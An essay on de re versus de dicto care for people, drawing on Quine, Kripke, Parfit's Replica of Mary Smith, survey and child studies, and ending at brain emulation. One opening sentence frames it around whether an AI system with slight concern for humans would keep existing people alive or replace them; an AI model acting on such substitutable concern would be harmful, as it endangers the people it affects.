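# Caring about particular people or caring that there are people, and whether copies and recreations can substitute

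## Two ways of caring about people

A person who wants humans to flourish may want this for particular people, such as her neighbour, her cousins, or perhaps each of the roughly eight billion people now alive. Or she may want there to be flourishing humans, whoever they are. The difference is seldom noticeable in ordinary life, because most of the humans who could flourish next year are already alive. It becomes noticeable when somebody proposes a substitute, such as an exact copy of a dead husband, a computer process run from a scan of his brain, or a new population to replace the old one. Philosophers have discussed such cases mainly in work on love and personal identity. The same question has come up in arguments over whether an AI system with a slight concern for humans would keep the existing ones alive.

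Care about particular individuals is usually called *de re* (Latin for "about the thing"), and only how things go for those individuals can satisfy it. Care that something fits a description, for example that there are flourishing humans, is called *de dicto* ("about what is said"), and anyone who fits the description can satisfy it. An outcome that would fulfil a desire is a *satisfier* of that desire. Most people presumably care in both ways, and "she wants humans to flourish" can describe either.

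### A certain sloop, or any sloop

The best-known example concerns a sailing boat. "I want a sloop", as Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, pointed out, may mean that there is a certain sloop, lying in some harbour, that the speaker wants. It may also mean that the speaker is tired of not having one and wants "mere relief from slooplessness". Quine called these readings relational and notional. With ∃x for "there is an x such that" and ∧ for "and", they come out as follows:

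- relational (de re): ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)
- notional (de dicto): I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

Both lines contain the same pieces in a different order. In the relational line, "there is" stands outside the wish, so the wish is about a particular boat. In the notional line, "there is" stands inside the wish, so someone can have the wish even if no such boat exists, just as someone can hunt unicorns. The same distinction applies to people. When Quine's Witold wishes for a president, he either has a particular candidate in mind or only wishes that his country had a form of government with a president.

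Cohen (2008), in teaching notes on the paper, remarks that the formulas make all this look like a simple matter of scope (what stands inside what). Quine had a reason to go beyond scope, which he illustrated with a man called Ralph. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and takes him for a spy. He has also once seen, at the beach, a grey-haired pillar of the community, and is sure that this man is no spy. Unknown to Ralph, both are the same man, Bernard Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe of Ortcutt that he is a spy? Quine's solution was to treat relational belief as a relation among a believer, a property and a person, which holds of the person under any name or description. Ralph then believes spyhood of Ortcutt and also believes its opposite of him, without contradicting himself, because he has never combined the two beliefs.

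Quine expected the treatment to carry over to wishing, hoping and fearing. If it does, a woman can wish her anonymous benefactor well and her tiresome neighbour ill without knowing that they are the same man. Her good wishes are still about him. Care is de re when it is about a particular person, even if the carer is quite wrong about who that person is.

### Three wishes in one sentence

"Wants humans to flourish" can describe at least three different wishes. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines are the only humans, and an outsider wants humans to flourish. Hx means "x is human", Fx means "x flourishes", ∀x means "every x" and → means "if … then".

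- (a) Of Ruth, the well-wisher wants that she flourish; of Omar, that he flourish; of Ines, that she flourish.
- (b) The well-wisher wants that ∃x(Hx ∧ Fx): that there be flourishing humans.
- (c) The well-wisher wants that ∀x(Hx → Fx): that whatever humans there are flourish.

Wish (a) is de re, while (b) and (c) are de dicto. A year later, we count only the people alive at that time.

| Outcome after a year | (a) these three flourish | (b) there are flourishing humans | (c) whatever humans there are flourish |
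|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Omar and Ines live on and flourish | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| The three are gone; Karl, Mei and Tomas live in their place and flourish | not satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| The three are gone and nobody takes their place | not satisfied | not satisfied | satisfied |
| Ruth, Omar and Ines flourish; Karl joins them and is wretched | satisfied | satisfied | not satisfied |

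The top two rows differ only under (a). A well-wisher who combines (b) and (c) wants there to be humans and wants all of them to flourish. That rules out the empty world and the wretched newcomer, but Karl, Mei and Tomas satisfy the combined wish just as well as the original three did. Wanting more humans, or happier ones, would not change this.

The empty world satisfies (c) because "every human flourishes" is false only if some human does not flourish, and an empty world has no humans. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. A well-wisher whose only aim was (c) could therefore achieve it by getting rid of everybody. Wishes about a particular person can have the same fault as de dicto wishes. For example, someone might want nothing more for Ruth than that she flourish if she is alive, and her death would satisfy that wish.

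The choice to count only the people alive at the end of the year matters a lot here. If (c) is instead a wish about every human who ever lives, and a life cut short is not a flourishing one, then killing the three prevents the wish from being satisfied, whoever comes after them, though a world that never had any humans would still satisfy it.

A satisfier is an outcome, not a feeling of satisfaction. If Karl, Mei and Tomas looked exactly like the people they replaced, the well-wisher might never notice and would feel content, but wish (a) would still have failed. The well-wisher need not exist in the outcome either. Turner's *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (2009) gives the example of a wish for world peace. If one possible world is peaceful and another is at war, the peaceful one fulfils the wish even if the person who made it exists in neither.

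### What ties a wish to one person

So far we have assumed that the well-wisher has Ruth in mind. Suppose the two have never met. What would make the wish about her? One answer is that Ruth is the person who fits a description the well-wisher has in mind. The other is the wish's history, a chain of contact that leads back to Ruth whatever the well-wisher believes about her.

The case that turned many philosophers towards history comes from Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* and is primarily about names. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually did the work and died, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and got the credit. If a name refers to whoever fits the description its users have in mind, then these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke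 thinks it is plain that they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

In Kripke's alternative picture, parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends. Other people pick up the name, each intending to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Someone far along this chain still refers to that person, even if most of what she believes about him is false. Kripke declined to call this a theory. He noted that the name "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint, but children who use it today probably do not refer to him, so not every such chain preserves reference.

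Kripke calls names *rigid designators* because they pick out the same individual in every possible situation in which that individual exists. The description "the President of the U.S. in 1970" is not rigid, because it picks out Nixon but would have picked out Humphrey if he had won. The name "Nixon" is rigid, since nobody except Nixon could have been Nixon.

Not everybody shares Kripke's reaction to the Gödel story. Grau and Pury (2013), in *Attitudes Towards Reference and Replaceability*, gave a version of it to 162 people, recruited partly through philosophy websites and partly through a paid survey platform. Of these, 96 said the name refers to the man who took the manuscript, and 66 said it refers to the man who did the work. A sample gathered this way cannot settle what names mean. Earlier studies had suggested that East Asian and Western respondents answer differently, though other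 researchers dispute this. The distinction between the two kinds of care does not depend on the outcome, because people can use a name either way and the disagreement is about which they ordinarily do. Kripke himself allows that a speaker may decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, and such a speaker would be talking about Schmidt.

A wish can be de dicto even when it is expressed with a proper name. Suppose someone wants a statue put up to Gödel, then learns that Schmidt actually proved the theorem. If she says the statue should of course go to Schmidt, she wanted all along to honour the discoverer. Kripke comes close to this point in a footnote, where he grants that a person who says "Gödel" may be mainly interested in whoever proved the theorem, even though the name still refers to Gödel.

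Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, asked what it takes for an attitude, and not only a name, to be about someone. He used portraits as his model. Whom a picture is of depends on how it came about, not on whom it resembles. A photograph of one twin resembles both but is of only the one who stood in front of the camera. A picture of Julius Caesar that has been recopied over the centuries until it looks like nobody is still a picture of Caesar. If an artist draws how she imagines people will look in a million years, and a living man happens to look exactly like that, the drawing is not of him.

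Kaplan then sets three conditions for a name (or a description or mental image) to represent a person to a thinker. The name must fit the person, it must be of that person in the causal sense just given, and it must be vivid, meaning detailed enough for the person to count as a character in the thinker's view of the world. "The shortest spy" fails the causal condition. Ralph may be right that there is such a person, but no particular person played a part in his forming that description, so it gives him no belief about any particular person. The detective's description fails the vividness condition. When Holmes looks at the victim, he can already speak of "the murderer", and the murderer has certainly had a causal effect on him, but there is not yet anyone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer.

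Kaplan was writing about belief, but if wishes work the same way, concern for future generations would always be de dicto. He denies that anyone can acquire de re beliefs about the first child of the twenty-second century by naming that child "Newman 1", since the child has had no effect on anyone yet. Nor could anyone care de re about nearly all living people, because no one has a vivid conception of eight billion others. A person who says that she cares about each human now alive must then either mean something looser or be mistaken about her own attitude. Kaplan does allow for looser senses. He remarks that weaker requirements on accuracy would yield further relational senses of belief, each of which may be worth studying. Much of what people call caring about humanity must rest on one of these weaker relations, if it is de re at all.

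### How to tell which kind of care it is

The wording of a wish is a poor guide to which kind of caring it expresses. A wish that the people now alive should flourish could be of either kind, because on a given day "the people now alive" picks out exactly the same individuals as a complete list of names. Kripke's distinction between fixing the reference of a term and giving its meaning is useful here. Someone may have fixed the length of a metre by pointing to a certain stick in Paris, but it still makes sense to say that the stick would have been longer than a metre if it had been heated. Similarly, a well-wisher may use "the people now alive" to settle whom she is talking about, and go on caring about those individuals even if the description stops fitting them. Or she may care about whoever fits the description, so that her wish would have applied equally to other people if they had been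 alive instead. The test is to ask which outcomes would satisfy the wish, and in particular whether it could be satisfied if different people took the place of these.

People also report desires without saying exactly what would satisfy them. A man who says he wants a cup of coffee does not want one made last Tuesday, though his sentence does not exclude it. Philosophers disagree about why. Some say the desire has a more specific content than the report. Others keep the simpler view that whatever makes the reported content true satisfies the desire, and explain the man's disappointment with old coffee in some other way. On either view, it would be rash to infer from "she wants there to be flourishing humans" that any flourishing humans would satisfy her.

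This makes the test harder to apply than it looks. Suppose she objects to exchanging Ruth, Omar and Ines for three other people. She may object because she cares about Ruth, Omar and Ines, or because she wants there to be flourishing humans and separately wants nobody to kill anyone. Neither of those last two wants is about anyone in particular. To find out which explanation is right, we have to remove the killing. Suppose instead that the three die of natural causes, on the same day whether or not they are replaced. If the arrival of Karl, Mei and Tomas then leaves her with everything she wanted, her care was de dicto.

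Some attitudes fit the scheme of wishes and satisfiers only indirectly, or not at all. When someone wants something, they want it to be the case that something is so, and one can ask whether it is. When someone loves, admires or fears Ruth, the object of the attitude is Ruth herself, and no statement would satisfy it by being true. Grau and Pury quote Robert Nozick's remark that in love "it is the other person, and not the characteristics, that is loved". Caring for a person is surely partly like this, but it also brings wishes (that she be well, that she not suffer, that she go on living), and these have satisfiers like any other wish. For an attitude whose object is a person, the corresponding test is whether it would pass to somebody else just like her.

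### Whom the care is about, and who the substitute is

"Just like her" is ambiguous. It can mean *numerical identity*, which is being one and the same individual, or *qualitative identity*, which is being exactly alike. Two distinct things can be exactly alike, as two prints from one negative are, and one person can change greatly over time, as Ruth does between eight and eighty. Numerical identity over time may not always have a sharp answer. Kripke gives the example of a table that is still the same table if one chip is replaced, but seems to be a different one if too many are. He accepts that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter.

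Every proposed substitute thus raises two questions: whether the care is about a particular individual, and whether the substitute is that individual. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. If the care is de dicto, the substitute's identity doesn't matter as long as it fits the description, though even that may be doubtful, since a computer process might flourish without being human. If the care is de re, the substitute has to be the same individual, however close the resemblance. Suppose a widow accepts an exact copy of her husband. She may believe that the copy is her husband, or she may believe that he is dead and want a man exactly like him. The two attitudes look the same from the outside, but convincing her that the copy is a different man could change her mind only in the first case.

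## An exact replica of someone you love

A replica is about the most tempting substitute for someone you love, because she has the same face, jokes and memories. Anyone who rejects her needs a reason other than a difference in these qualities. The standard case comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined falling in love with a woman called Mary Smith, who then enters a machine that destroys her body and builds an exact copy. He claimed that he would love the copy, and that he ought to.

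### Mary Smith and the Replicator

The machine Parfit (1987) describes in *A Response* has two parts. A Scanner destroys a person's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, and a Replicator then uses new matter to make a brain and body just like the old ones. Parfit assumes that the resulting person, the Replica, is psychologically as well as physically just like the original.

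Mary Smith lives in a community where a machine gives everyone over thirty a new body and brain once a year. As Milligan explains in *The Duplication of Love's Reasons*, the new body is modelled on the person's body at thirty, and the new brain on their brain as it was when they entered the machine, so people grow wiser but hardly age. Milligan adds that the machine would also need to repair the brain, or everyone would eventually become senile in a healthy body. Parfit imagines himself as a newcomer who falls in love with Mary Smith before her next visit to the machine.

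Parfit says that ordinary love is concerned with the other person's changing mental life, and that mutual love involves a shared history. Mary Smith's identical twin could not simply take her place, then, because the twin remembers nothing that Mary and her lover did together. The Replica seems to remember all of this through what Parfit calls "quasi-memories", which are just like memories except that the experience may have been somebody else's. Since the Replica also has Mary's character and a body exactly like hers, Parfit thinks that a lover could refuse her only for one of several bad reasons. When he says that the lover "ought" to love the Replica, he means that the best kind of love would extend to her, not that there is a moral duty to love her.

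In the community Parfit imagines, people are copied often, but two copies of the same person never exist at once. He took the setting from Thomas Nagel, who held that a person cannot outlive her brain. If Nagel is right, the woman Parfit met dies the next time she is copied. Parfit replies that a "series-person" continues, by which he means a single line of psychological continuity that runs through many bodies and never branches. He can love the series-person, and this would still be love of a particular individual, because a series-person is an individual. If Nagel is wrong, Mary Smith herself moves to a new body every year, so nobody has replaced her.

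On this reading, the newcomer cares de re about one individual, and the Replica is the next stretch of that individual's life, so the passage does not recommend de dicto care. Parfit has changed who the substitute is. It would not follow that a man in our world, whose wife has had one body all her life and expected to keep it, should welcome a copy of her.

Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, thinks that Parfit's view commits him to more than this. Elsewhere in his book, Parfit argues that psychological continuity and connectedness, whatever causes them, are what matters in survival, rather than identity. A replica made tomorrow in an ordinary town would have both, so Parfit is committed to saying that it would be irrational for her husband to insist on the original. Grau apologizes for the crudeness of the label but calls this a descriptivist conception of love, on which the beloved is whoever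 fits the description.

The label is slightly unfair, because philosophers usually take quasi-memories to derive in some way from the experiences they seem to be memories of. A woman on a distant planet who resembled Mary Smith in every detail by coincidence would have no quasi-memories of Mary Smith's life, and Parfit's argument would not apply to her. The lover in his example wants a woman whose mind derives from the one he fell in love with, which takes more than resemblance but does not require her to be the same woman.

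### A love that works like a proper name

People who would refuse the Replica usually start from Robert Nozick's remark that we love the person and not her characteristics. In the same passage, Nozick compares love to justice, since both depend on what actually happened. A man may fall in love with a woman because of certain characteristics, but his love does not transfer to someone who has more of them, and it can continue after she loses them. Nozick admitted that he found this puzzling.

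In his essay "Love De Re" (1986), Robert Kraut suggested that proper names behave the same way. Parents may choose a name because of some feature of the baby, but once the name is hers, it does not transfer to another baby with that feature. Kraut supposed, as Kripke had, that a person's origin is essential to her, so nobody with a different origin could be Lisa, however similar they were. A replica put together last Tuesday has a different origin, so the name "Lisa" does not apply to it and love for Lisa is not directed at it. Kraut concluded that we can find out whom or what an attitude is about by asking whether something else could take the place of its object.

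The obvious objection is that people do love one another for their wit, kindness or yellow hair, and can usually say so. In *The Individual as an Object of Love*, Saunders and Stern (2023) collect the difficulties that follow if a lover responds only to such properties. If Alighieri loves Beatrice for her properties, he has the same reason to love everybody who shares them. If Carmen has all of Beatrice's lovable properties and a few more, he has reason to leave Beatrice for her. Yet if we set all of Beatrice's properties aside, it is hard to see what remains for him to love.

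Grau replies that what starts a love need not be its object. People first picked out water by its look and feel, but the word came to stand for the substance itself, and a different substance with the same look and feel would not be water. Similarly, Alighieri may be drawn to Beatrice by her wit and come to love Beatrice herself. This doesn't mean that he loves some featureless thing behind her qualities. Grau borrows Kripke's remark that a table is wooden and brown without being either a mere bundle of properties or a mysterious something underneath them. Saunders and Stern accept the distinction between the grounds of love and its object, but they think it leaves unexplained how a quality that many people have can be a reason to love only one of them.

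In a reply that began as a comment on Kraut's paper, Amélie Rorty doubted that anyone really wants what Kraut describes. She quoted a Yeats poem in which only God could love a woman for herself alone and not for her yellow hair. Rorty thought that people who ask to be loved for themselves are really worried about whether the love will last. She thought they ought to want a love in which both partners keep changing because of each other and notice the changes. She said that a man who loved his wife at sixty exactly as he had loved her at twenty would be a lunatic.

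Grau thinks that most of this does not apply to Kraut's view, because Rorty changes the meaning of "rigid". Kraut meant that love is for the person. Rorty first takes a rigid love to be one that survives every possible change in the beloved, and later one that resists change. Kraut explicitly denied that love survives every change, and nothing in his view implies that it resists change. If anything, a man who loves only his wife's qualities has more reason to want her to stay as she is, since every change puts his love at risk. Grau also gives a case to show that whether love will last is a separate question from whether it is for the person. Someone with a month to live knows that his relationship will be short, but he may still want to know whether his partner loves him or only his skill at croquet and his blue eyes.

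That case shows that wanting constancy and wanting to be the object of love are different desires. Rorty could still be right that the second usually grows out of fear that the first won't be satisfied. That would explain where the second desire comes from but leave open what would satisfy it.

The more serious disagreement is over why a shared past matters. Hugh LaFollette, following Rorty, says that Jane would not drop her friend Sarah for Sarah's double, because Jane and Sarah have shared experiences and settled ways of getting on together. Parfit would agree, since he says much the same about Mary Smith's twin. But an exact replica of Sarah would have the same memories and settled ways. If the past matters because of what it makes possible from now on, the replica would make the same things possible. Kraut and Grau think the past also matters in itself, and a replica, however exact, did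 not share that past with Jane.

### Refusing a copy for some other reason

We can conclude more from Kraut's test when a man accepts the replica than when he refuses it. If he knows that she is a different woman but is still content with her and feels he has nothing left to mourn, he probably did not care about his wife in particular.

Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* gives an example that shows why. A collector who wants one of Jimi Hendrix's guitars will refuse a perfect copy made this morning, because Hendrix never played it, but he may be happy to exchange one of Hendrix's guitars for another. Similarly, a buyer who insists on a natural diamond will refuse an artificial one but accept any other natural stone of the same quality. Both care about history, but only de dicto: they want something that fits a description, and the description includes a past that no new copy has.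 A man who wants a wife from his own village, and would be content with any of several women, would also have a reason to refuse a newly made replica. To tell him apart from a man who loves one particular woman, we would have to offer him another woman from the village.

Grau is mainly concerned with value in that essay. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature, so two exactly similar things must have the same intrinsic value. By that definition, a replica is worth as much as the original. If the original is still irreplaceable to someone, this must be because of that person's relationship to the original. Grau points to the history they share, especially what they have done together as responsible agents. So the man who refuses the replica can agree that she is as good a person as his wife.

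The best-known versions of the replica case involve a death, but Grau offers one that does not. A close friend moves permanently to a planet exactly like ours and continues the same life there, while a newly made duplicate takes over her job and friendships here. Grau expects most people to find the exchange disturbing. He adds that if you were the one exchanged and your friend did not mind, you would feel insulted and might wonder whether she had ever loved you.

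The friend is doing well on the other planet, so the wish that she flourish is satisfied. What is clearly lost in this exchange is the chance to go on sharing a life with her, so that wish fails. Both wishes are de re, and love normally brings both, but a replica affects them differently. If the replica is a different woman, she cannot satisfy either wish. Making her defeats the wish that the friend flourish only in the version where the machine destroys the original.

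Cloned pets come closest to a real example. Grau begins his essay with a dog called Missy, whose wealthy owners backed a $2.3 million research project to clone her. They accepted that the new dog would not be Missy but thought it would be the next best thing. Some critics called the owners too sentimental, but Grau thinks they were not sentimental enough. He imagines Missy complaining indignantly that a love so easily transferred was never love for her.

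Grau's charge seems too quick. The owners may have wanted Missy to live as long as possible and, knowing that she would die, wanted a dog like her afterwards. The first wish is about Missy, and the second is a de dicto wish that any sufficiently similar dog would satisfy. People who have lost a dog often get another of the same breed, and nobody infers that they did not love the first one. The charge would be fair if the clone's arrival had ended the owners' grief. A clone would also share only Missy's genes and have none of her memories of the family, whereas Mary Smith's Replica does have Mary's memories.

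### What makes the beloved irreplaceable

Harry Frankfurt denied that a lover needs to say why no replica will do. He thought love was a settled concern for someone that gives the lover reasons to act but is not itself a response to reasons. The lover's concern is for this individual "in its sheer particularity", so nothing could count as an equivalent. Frankfurt was not sure how he would react to meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter, but he was sure he would not conclude that his love had been a mistake, as if it had depended on there being nobody else quite like her. The view that love has no reasons at all seems too extreme to Saunders and Stern, because a woman's humour surely gives some reason to love her.

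Niko Kolodny thinks there is a reason, and that it lies in the relationship. To love someone is in part to value your relationship with her, and a relationship consists partly of its history. This account handles the Replica well. She seems to remember the wedding but wasn't there, so the husband doesn't have with her the relationship that gives him his reason. But Saunders and Stern observe that having been my wife for thirty years is one more property of my wife, and loving her for it may fall short of loving her herself, just as loving her for her humour does. If I instead value the thirty years themselves, I no longer seem to be valuing her.

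Kreft objects to Kolodny by describing parents who lose a child and later have another. They again have a relationship of the same valuable type, but the second child in no way makes up for the loss of the first. She thinks a theory must explain why losing the beloved injures the lover personally, in a way that it does not injure other people who also regret the death. It must also explain why the lover believes that it would wrong the beloved to treat her as replaceable.

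The second condition is less familiar, and Kreft supports it with a story about two small children. Ada's parents are offered the chance to exchange her for Eva, who has everything they value in Ada and sleeps better. Ada would go to a good home and never know about the exchange. In a moment of confusion they agree, then realize their mistake and call it off before anything happens. They would still feel guilty towards Ada, although she has lost nothing. Frankfurt can say that they briefly lost sight of their own aims, but that is a failing towards themselves, not towards Ada. Kolodny can say that they nearly ended a valuable relationship, but that does not seem to be what they feel guilty about either.

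Kreft proposes that love is a desire for the other as a person, someone with her own view of the world, and especially for an open-ended "deep conversation" with her. On this view, every person is irreplaceable simply as a person, and the desire makes the lover vulnerable to that fact. But an exact replica is also a person, has the same view of the world, and could continue the conversation mid-sentence. The desire excludes the replica only if it was from the start a desire to talk to the original woman and nobody else. In that case the desire is already de re, or about a particular individual, and the account describes the attachment without explaining how it came to be about her.

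Grau is content to leave this attachment to individuals unexplained. He follows Kenneth Henley, who asks why it should matter to you that you go on living and flourish, and not merely that somebody like you does. "Because I am I" doesn't answer the question, but few people conclude that the concern is a mistake. Mark Johnston makes the related point that if someone asks us to justify our loyalty to particular people by showing that it makes the world go better, we can ask what justifies caring that the world goes better. On this view, many justifications start from attachment to individuals. The attachment isn't based on reasons, but that doesn't make it irrational, and we can keep it unless somebody shows that it is unreasonable.

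Parfit believed he had shown that ordinary concern for one's own identity is mistaken about what matters, so the comparison with self-concern would not have persuaded him. Both sides agree that love of a particular person and concern for oneself are either both justified or both mistaken. They disagree about which, and the psychology of love will not settle the disagreement.

### Coming to love the Replica

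One could love the Replica without loving her as if she were Mary Smith. Milligan grants that the psychological pressure to respond to a replica would be immense, and that there might well be good reasons to love her. But he objects that Parfit assumes these must be the same reasons there were for loving Mary Smith. Parfit could be right that he would love the Replica, and even that he ought to, but wrong about the reasons.

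Parfit says too little about Mary Smith for anyone to check this, so Milligan turns to Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. Its hero, Kelvin, arrives at a research station above an ocean that can produce living duplicates of people its visitors have lost. The ocean sends him a copy of his wife, Rheya, who killed herself years before. He feels partly to blame for her death. He tricks the first copy into a rocket and shoots her into space. He comes to love the second, or says he does, though he knows she is not his wife.

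Milligan sorts the reasons Kelvin might have for loving each woman into three groups. Some apply only to the dead Rheya. She was there when he needed somebody, and she loved him through her own agency, when she might not have. The duplicate loves him because she was made that way, so her love is no particular tribute to him. Other reasons, such as a sense of humour or gentleness, apply to both women. The rest apply only to the duplicate. She is vulnerable in a way the first Rheya never was, she and Kelvin are facing an extreme situation together, and he is a little like a parent to her because she came partly from his memories and guilt.

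New reasons also take time to have an effect. Milligan holds that when we love someone, some of our own desires come to depend on how things go for that person, and this dependence develops gradually. The duplicate can love Kelvin at once because she arrives with Rheya's feelings already in place, but he needs time to love her. At first he can either mistake her for his wife, in which case he is still loving his wife, or recognise her as someone new, whom he has reasons to come to love but does not love yet.

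Milligan establishes that a widower who lives happily with a replica of his wife has not thereby shown that his care was de dicto, because he may have cared de re about one woman and later about another. Milligan does not claim to have proved that nobody could ever duplicate a complete set of reasons for love. Parfit can also reply that "she was the one who was there" counts against the duplicate only if being there is not carried over by continuity of mind, which he thinks carries over everything worth having.

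### The original beside her Replica

Now suppose the machine copies Mary Smith without destroying her, and two women walk out. In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman discusses a similar case, Parfit's Branch-Line Case, in which Parfit imagines himself being copied. An improved scanner leaves his body intact while the Replicator builds his copy on Mars. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within a few days. He talks it over with his Replica by videophone.

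Having both women in the room rules out some explanations of the lover's behaviour. In the original story, a man who embraced the Replica might have believed that she was Mary Smith, but he can hardly believe this with Mary Smith standing next to her. A man who recoiled might have been reacting to a death, but in this version nobody has died.

Parfit made his claim about Mary Smith for a world in which copies come one at a time, and he accepted that several copies at once would change things. Bernard Williams had feared that if love is not for a particular body, it must be for a type of person, which any number of copies could fit. Parfit agreed that such a love would be disturbing and would threaten much that we value, but he denied that we would be driven to it. A man surrounded by copies might come to love one of them, or two or three, because of the history he went on to share with them.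 On this view, he has little reason to prefer one woman over another when they come out of the machine, but may have good reason a year later.

For Kraut and Grau, he immediately has a reason to prefer one of the women, since only she has ever met him. The disagreement is clearest if a mix-up has left nobody, including the women, knowing which of them walked in, since both remember doing so. Kraut's lover would badly want to find out, although nothing he could see or hear would help him. If Parfit is right, it should hardly matter to him. Most people would probably want to know.

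But suppose he goes home with one of them without knowing which she is, and learns ten years later that she is the Replica. It would be strange if he then left her for the other woman. Grau can explain why, because on his account a shared history ties two people together, and these two now have ten years of it. The comparison with proper names explains this less well, because origin alone was supposed to fix whom he loves, and after ten years much of his love is for someone with the wrong origin. Still, he shared the early years with the other woman, and he might reasonably feel that he owes her something.

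Parfit's view is harder to defend in the case of the damaged heart. If Mary Smith had only a few days to live and her Replica were in perfect health, the Replica would have, by Parfit's standard, very nearly everything that her lover valued, so he should be largely consoled. If he told Mary Smith so, she would have the same complaint that Grau gives to the dog, since he does not seem to have wanted her to live.

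The Replica can also complain that if his love is entirely for Mary Smith, he will treat her as a stranger. She remembers falling in love with this man, loves him now, and did not choose to come into existence as a copy. Milligan's account serves her best because it gives him reasons to come to love her that don't depend on pretending she is Mary Smith.

### What people say about replicas

So far the evidence about how people would react has come mostly from philosophers imagining their own reactions. Grau and Pury also gave replica cases to the people who had answered their question about Gödel and Schmidt. They wanted to know whether those who had sided with Kripke about the name (the Kripkeans) would also be more attached to particular individuals than those who had not (the descriptivists), as one might expect from Kraut's analogy.

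Every participant read stories about a pair of shoes, a pet, a loved one, and an acquaintance such as a waiter or cashier. In each story, the original is destroyed, painlessly if it is alive, and replaced with an exact duplicate. The duplicate pet and people have copies of the original's memories and traits, and the duplicate people believe that they are the originals. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to feel the same way about the duplicate and how appropriate that would be. The mean ratings were as follows.

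| What the duplicate replaces | Likely to feel the same: descriptivists | Likely: Kripkeans | Appropriate to feel the same: descriptivists | Appropriate: Kripkeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loved one | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| A pet | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| An acquaintance | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Shoes | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The Kripkeans gave lower ratings throughout, but the differences were statistically significant only for the loved one and the pet. The differences were also small, with answers to the Gödel question accounting for about 3 or 4 percent of the variation in ratings for a loved one. Grau and Pury sorted people by that single question, which is a weak basis for their tentative suggestion that people divide into two temperaments, one more concerned with the past than the other.

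Responses depended far more on what was duplicated than on which group was answering. Both groups thought it much less appropriate to feel the same about a duplicate of a loved one than about duplicate shoes, and even the descriptivists' averages for a loved one were below 4, the middle of the scale. Descriptivists about names therefore do not, on the whole, share Parfit's view of love, though they are slightly closer to it than the other group.

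Sentiment had a weaker effect than one might expect. Some participants read that a second pair of shoes was a gift from a friend, and others that it was their favourite pair. The gift group rated it less appropriate to feel the same about the duplicates (4.5 against 5.1), but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. The groups did not differ reliably in how likely they were to feel the same. People who more strongly agreed that a pet is a member of the family were somewhat less willing to accept a duplicate pet, with correlations of about −0.2.

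For shoes, pets and loved ones, people thought it more appropriate to feel the same about the new one than likely that they would. Oddly, this reversed for acquaintances such as a waiter or cashier. People expected to feel much the same about the new one, but thought this slightly less appropriate than likely. Grau and Pury suspect that we tend to see such people in terms of what they do for us, while knowing that we ought not to. If so, many people accept that they owe de re concern to more people than they feel it for.

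It is harder to say why participants gave low ratings for loved ones. Every story included the destruction of the original, so horror or grief at that may have influenced the answers. Grau and Pury asked participants how confident they were that the duplicate was a different individual from the original, but they left the answers out of the analysis because people might have taken the question to be about how good the copy was. It is therefore impossible to tell from the published ratings which participants thought the duplicate was a different person and which had some other objection.

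Many participants also seem to have doubted that the copy would be exact. When asked how likely the duplicate was to feel the same about them as the original had, they gave an average rating of 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, even though the duplicate in the story had all the original's memories and traits. Participants who had studied more philosophy tended to give higher ratings, perhaps because practice with unlikely stories makes it easier to accept their premises.

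### Children and the copying machine

Young children can be strongly attached to one particular object. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed young children a machine that could apparently copy anything. It was a conjuror's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the replicas, as University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* explains. Some of the children, who were about four and a half, took the same blanket or soft toy to bed every night. A quarter of these children refused to let the machine copy it, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. Children were readier to accept an identical replacement for a toy that was merely a favourite. Fear that the machine would damage the blanket might explain the refusals, but not why children who had allowed the copying still wanted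 the original.

In a second study, with children of six or seven, Hood and Bloom used cups and spoons that had supposedly belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children often valued these more than identical copies, but showed no such preference when the original was valuable only because it was silver. Hood and Bloom conclude that young children form attachments to individuals that do not depend on any perceptible property. The blanket is better evidence for this than the spoon. Like the collector of Hendrix's guitars, a child who wants a spoon the Queen has used might be just as pleased with another of her spoons. A child who wants their own blanket is much less likely to accept another child's old one.

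In a later study, *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind* (2012), Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds the machine as it appeared to duplicate a live hamster. According to Scientific American, most of the children thought the second hamster had the same physical traits, such as a broken tooth, but about half thought it did not share the first one's memories. When the experimenters introduced the first hamster by name, as Dax, about 70 percent doubted that mental traits had been copied. The children were more willing to believe that the machine could copy events recorded on a digital camera than that it could copy a hamster's memories.

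If adults keep some of this doubt, part of the resistance that Grau and Pury measured was to an incomplete copy. Even a man who loves Mary Smith only for her qualities could object to a copy without her memories, since it would lack some of those qualities.

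## A brain scanned, stored and run later

Mary Smith's Replica had a body exactly like Mary's. An emulation, a computer process that reproduces the working of a particular scanned brain, is meant to keep a person's memories and character without her body. Because a scan is only data, an emulation may be started years after the brain is gone, and whoever holds the data can start one emulation, several or none.

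Suppose Ruth is dying and asks a laboratory to scan her brain. Technicians freeze it, take it apart layer by layer, and record where the neurons in each layer are and how they connect. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, reports a widespread view that a method like this, which destroys the brain, may be the first to become feasible. The data stay in an archive for thirty years, until somebody loads them into a computer model of how neurons behave and runs it. A voice then asks for Ruth's brother, Omar.

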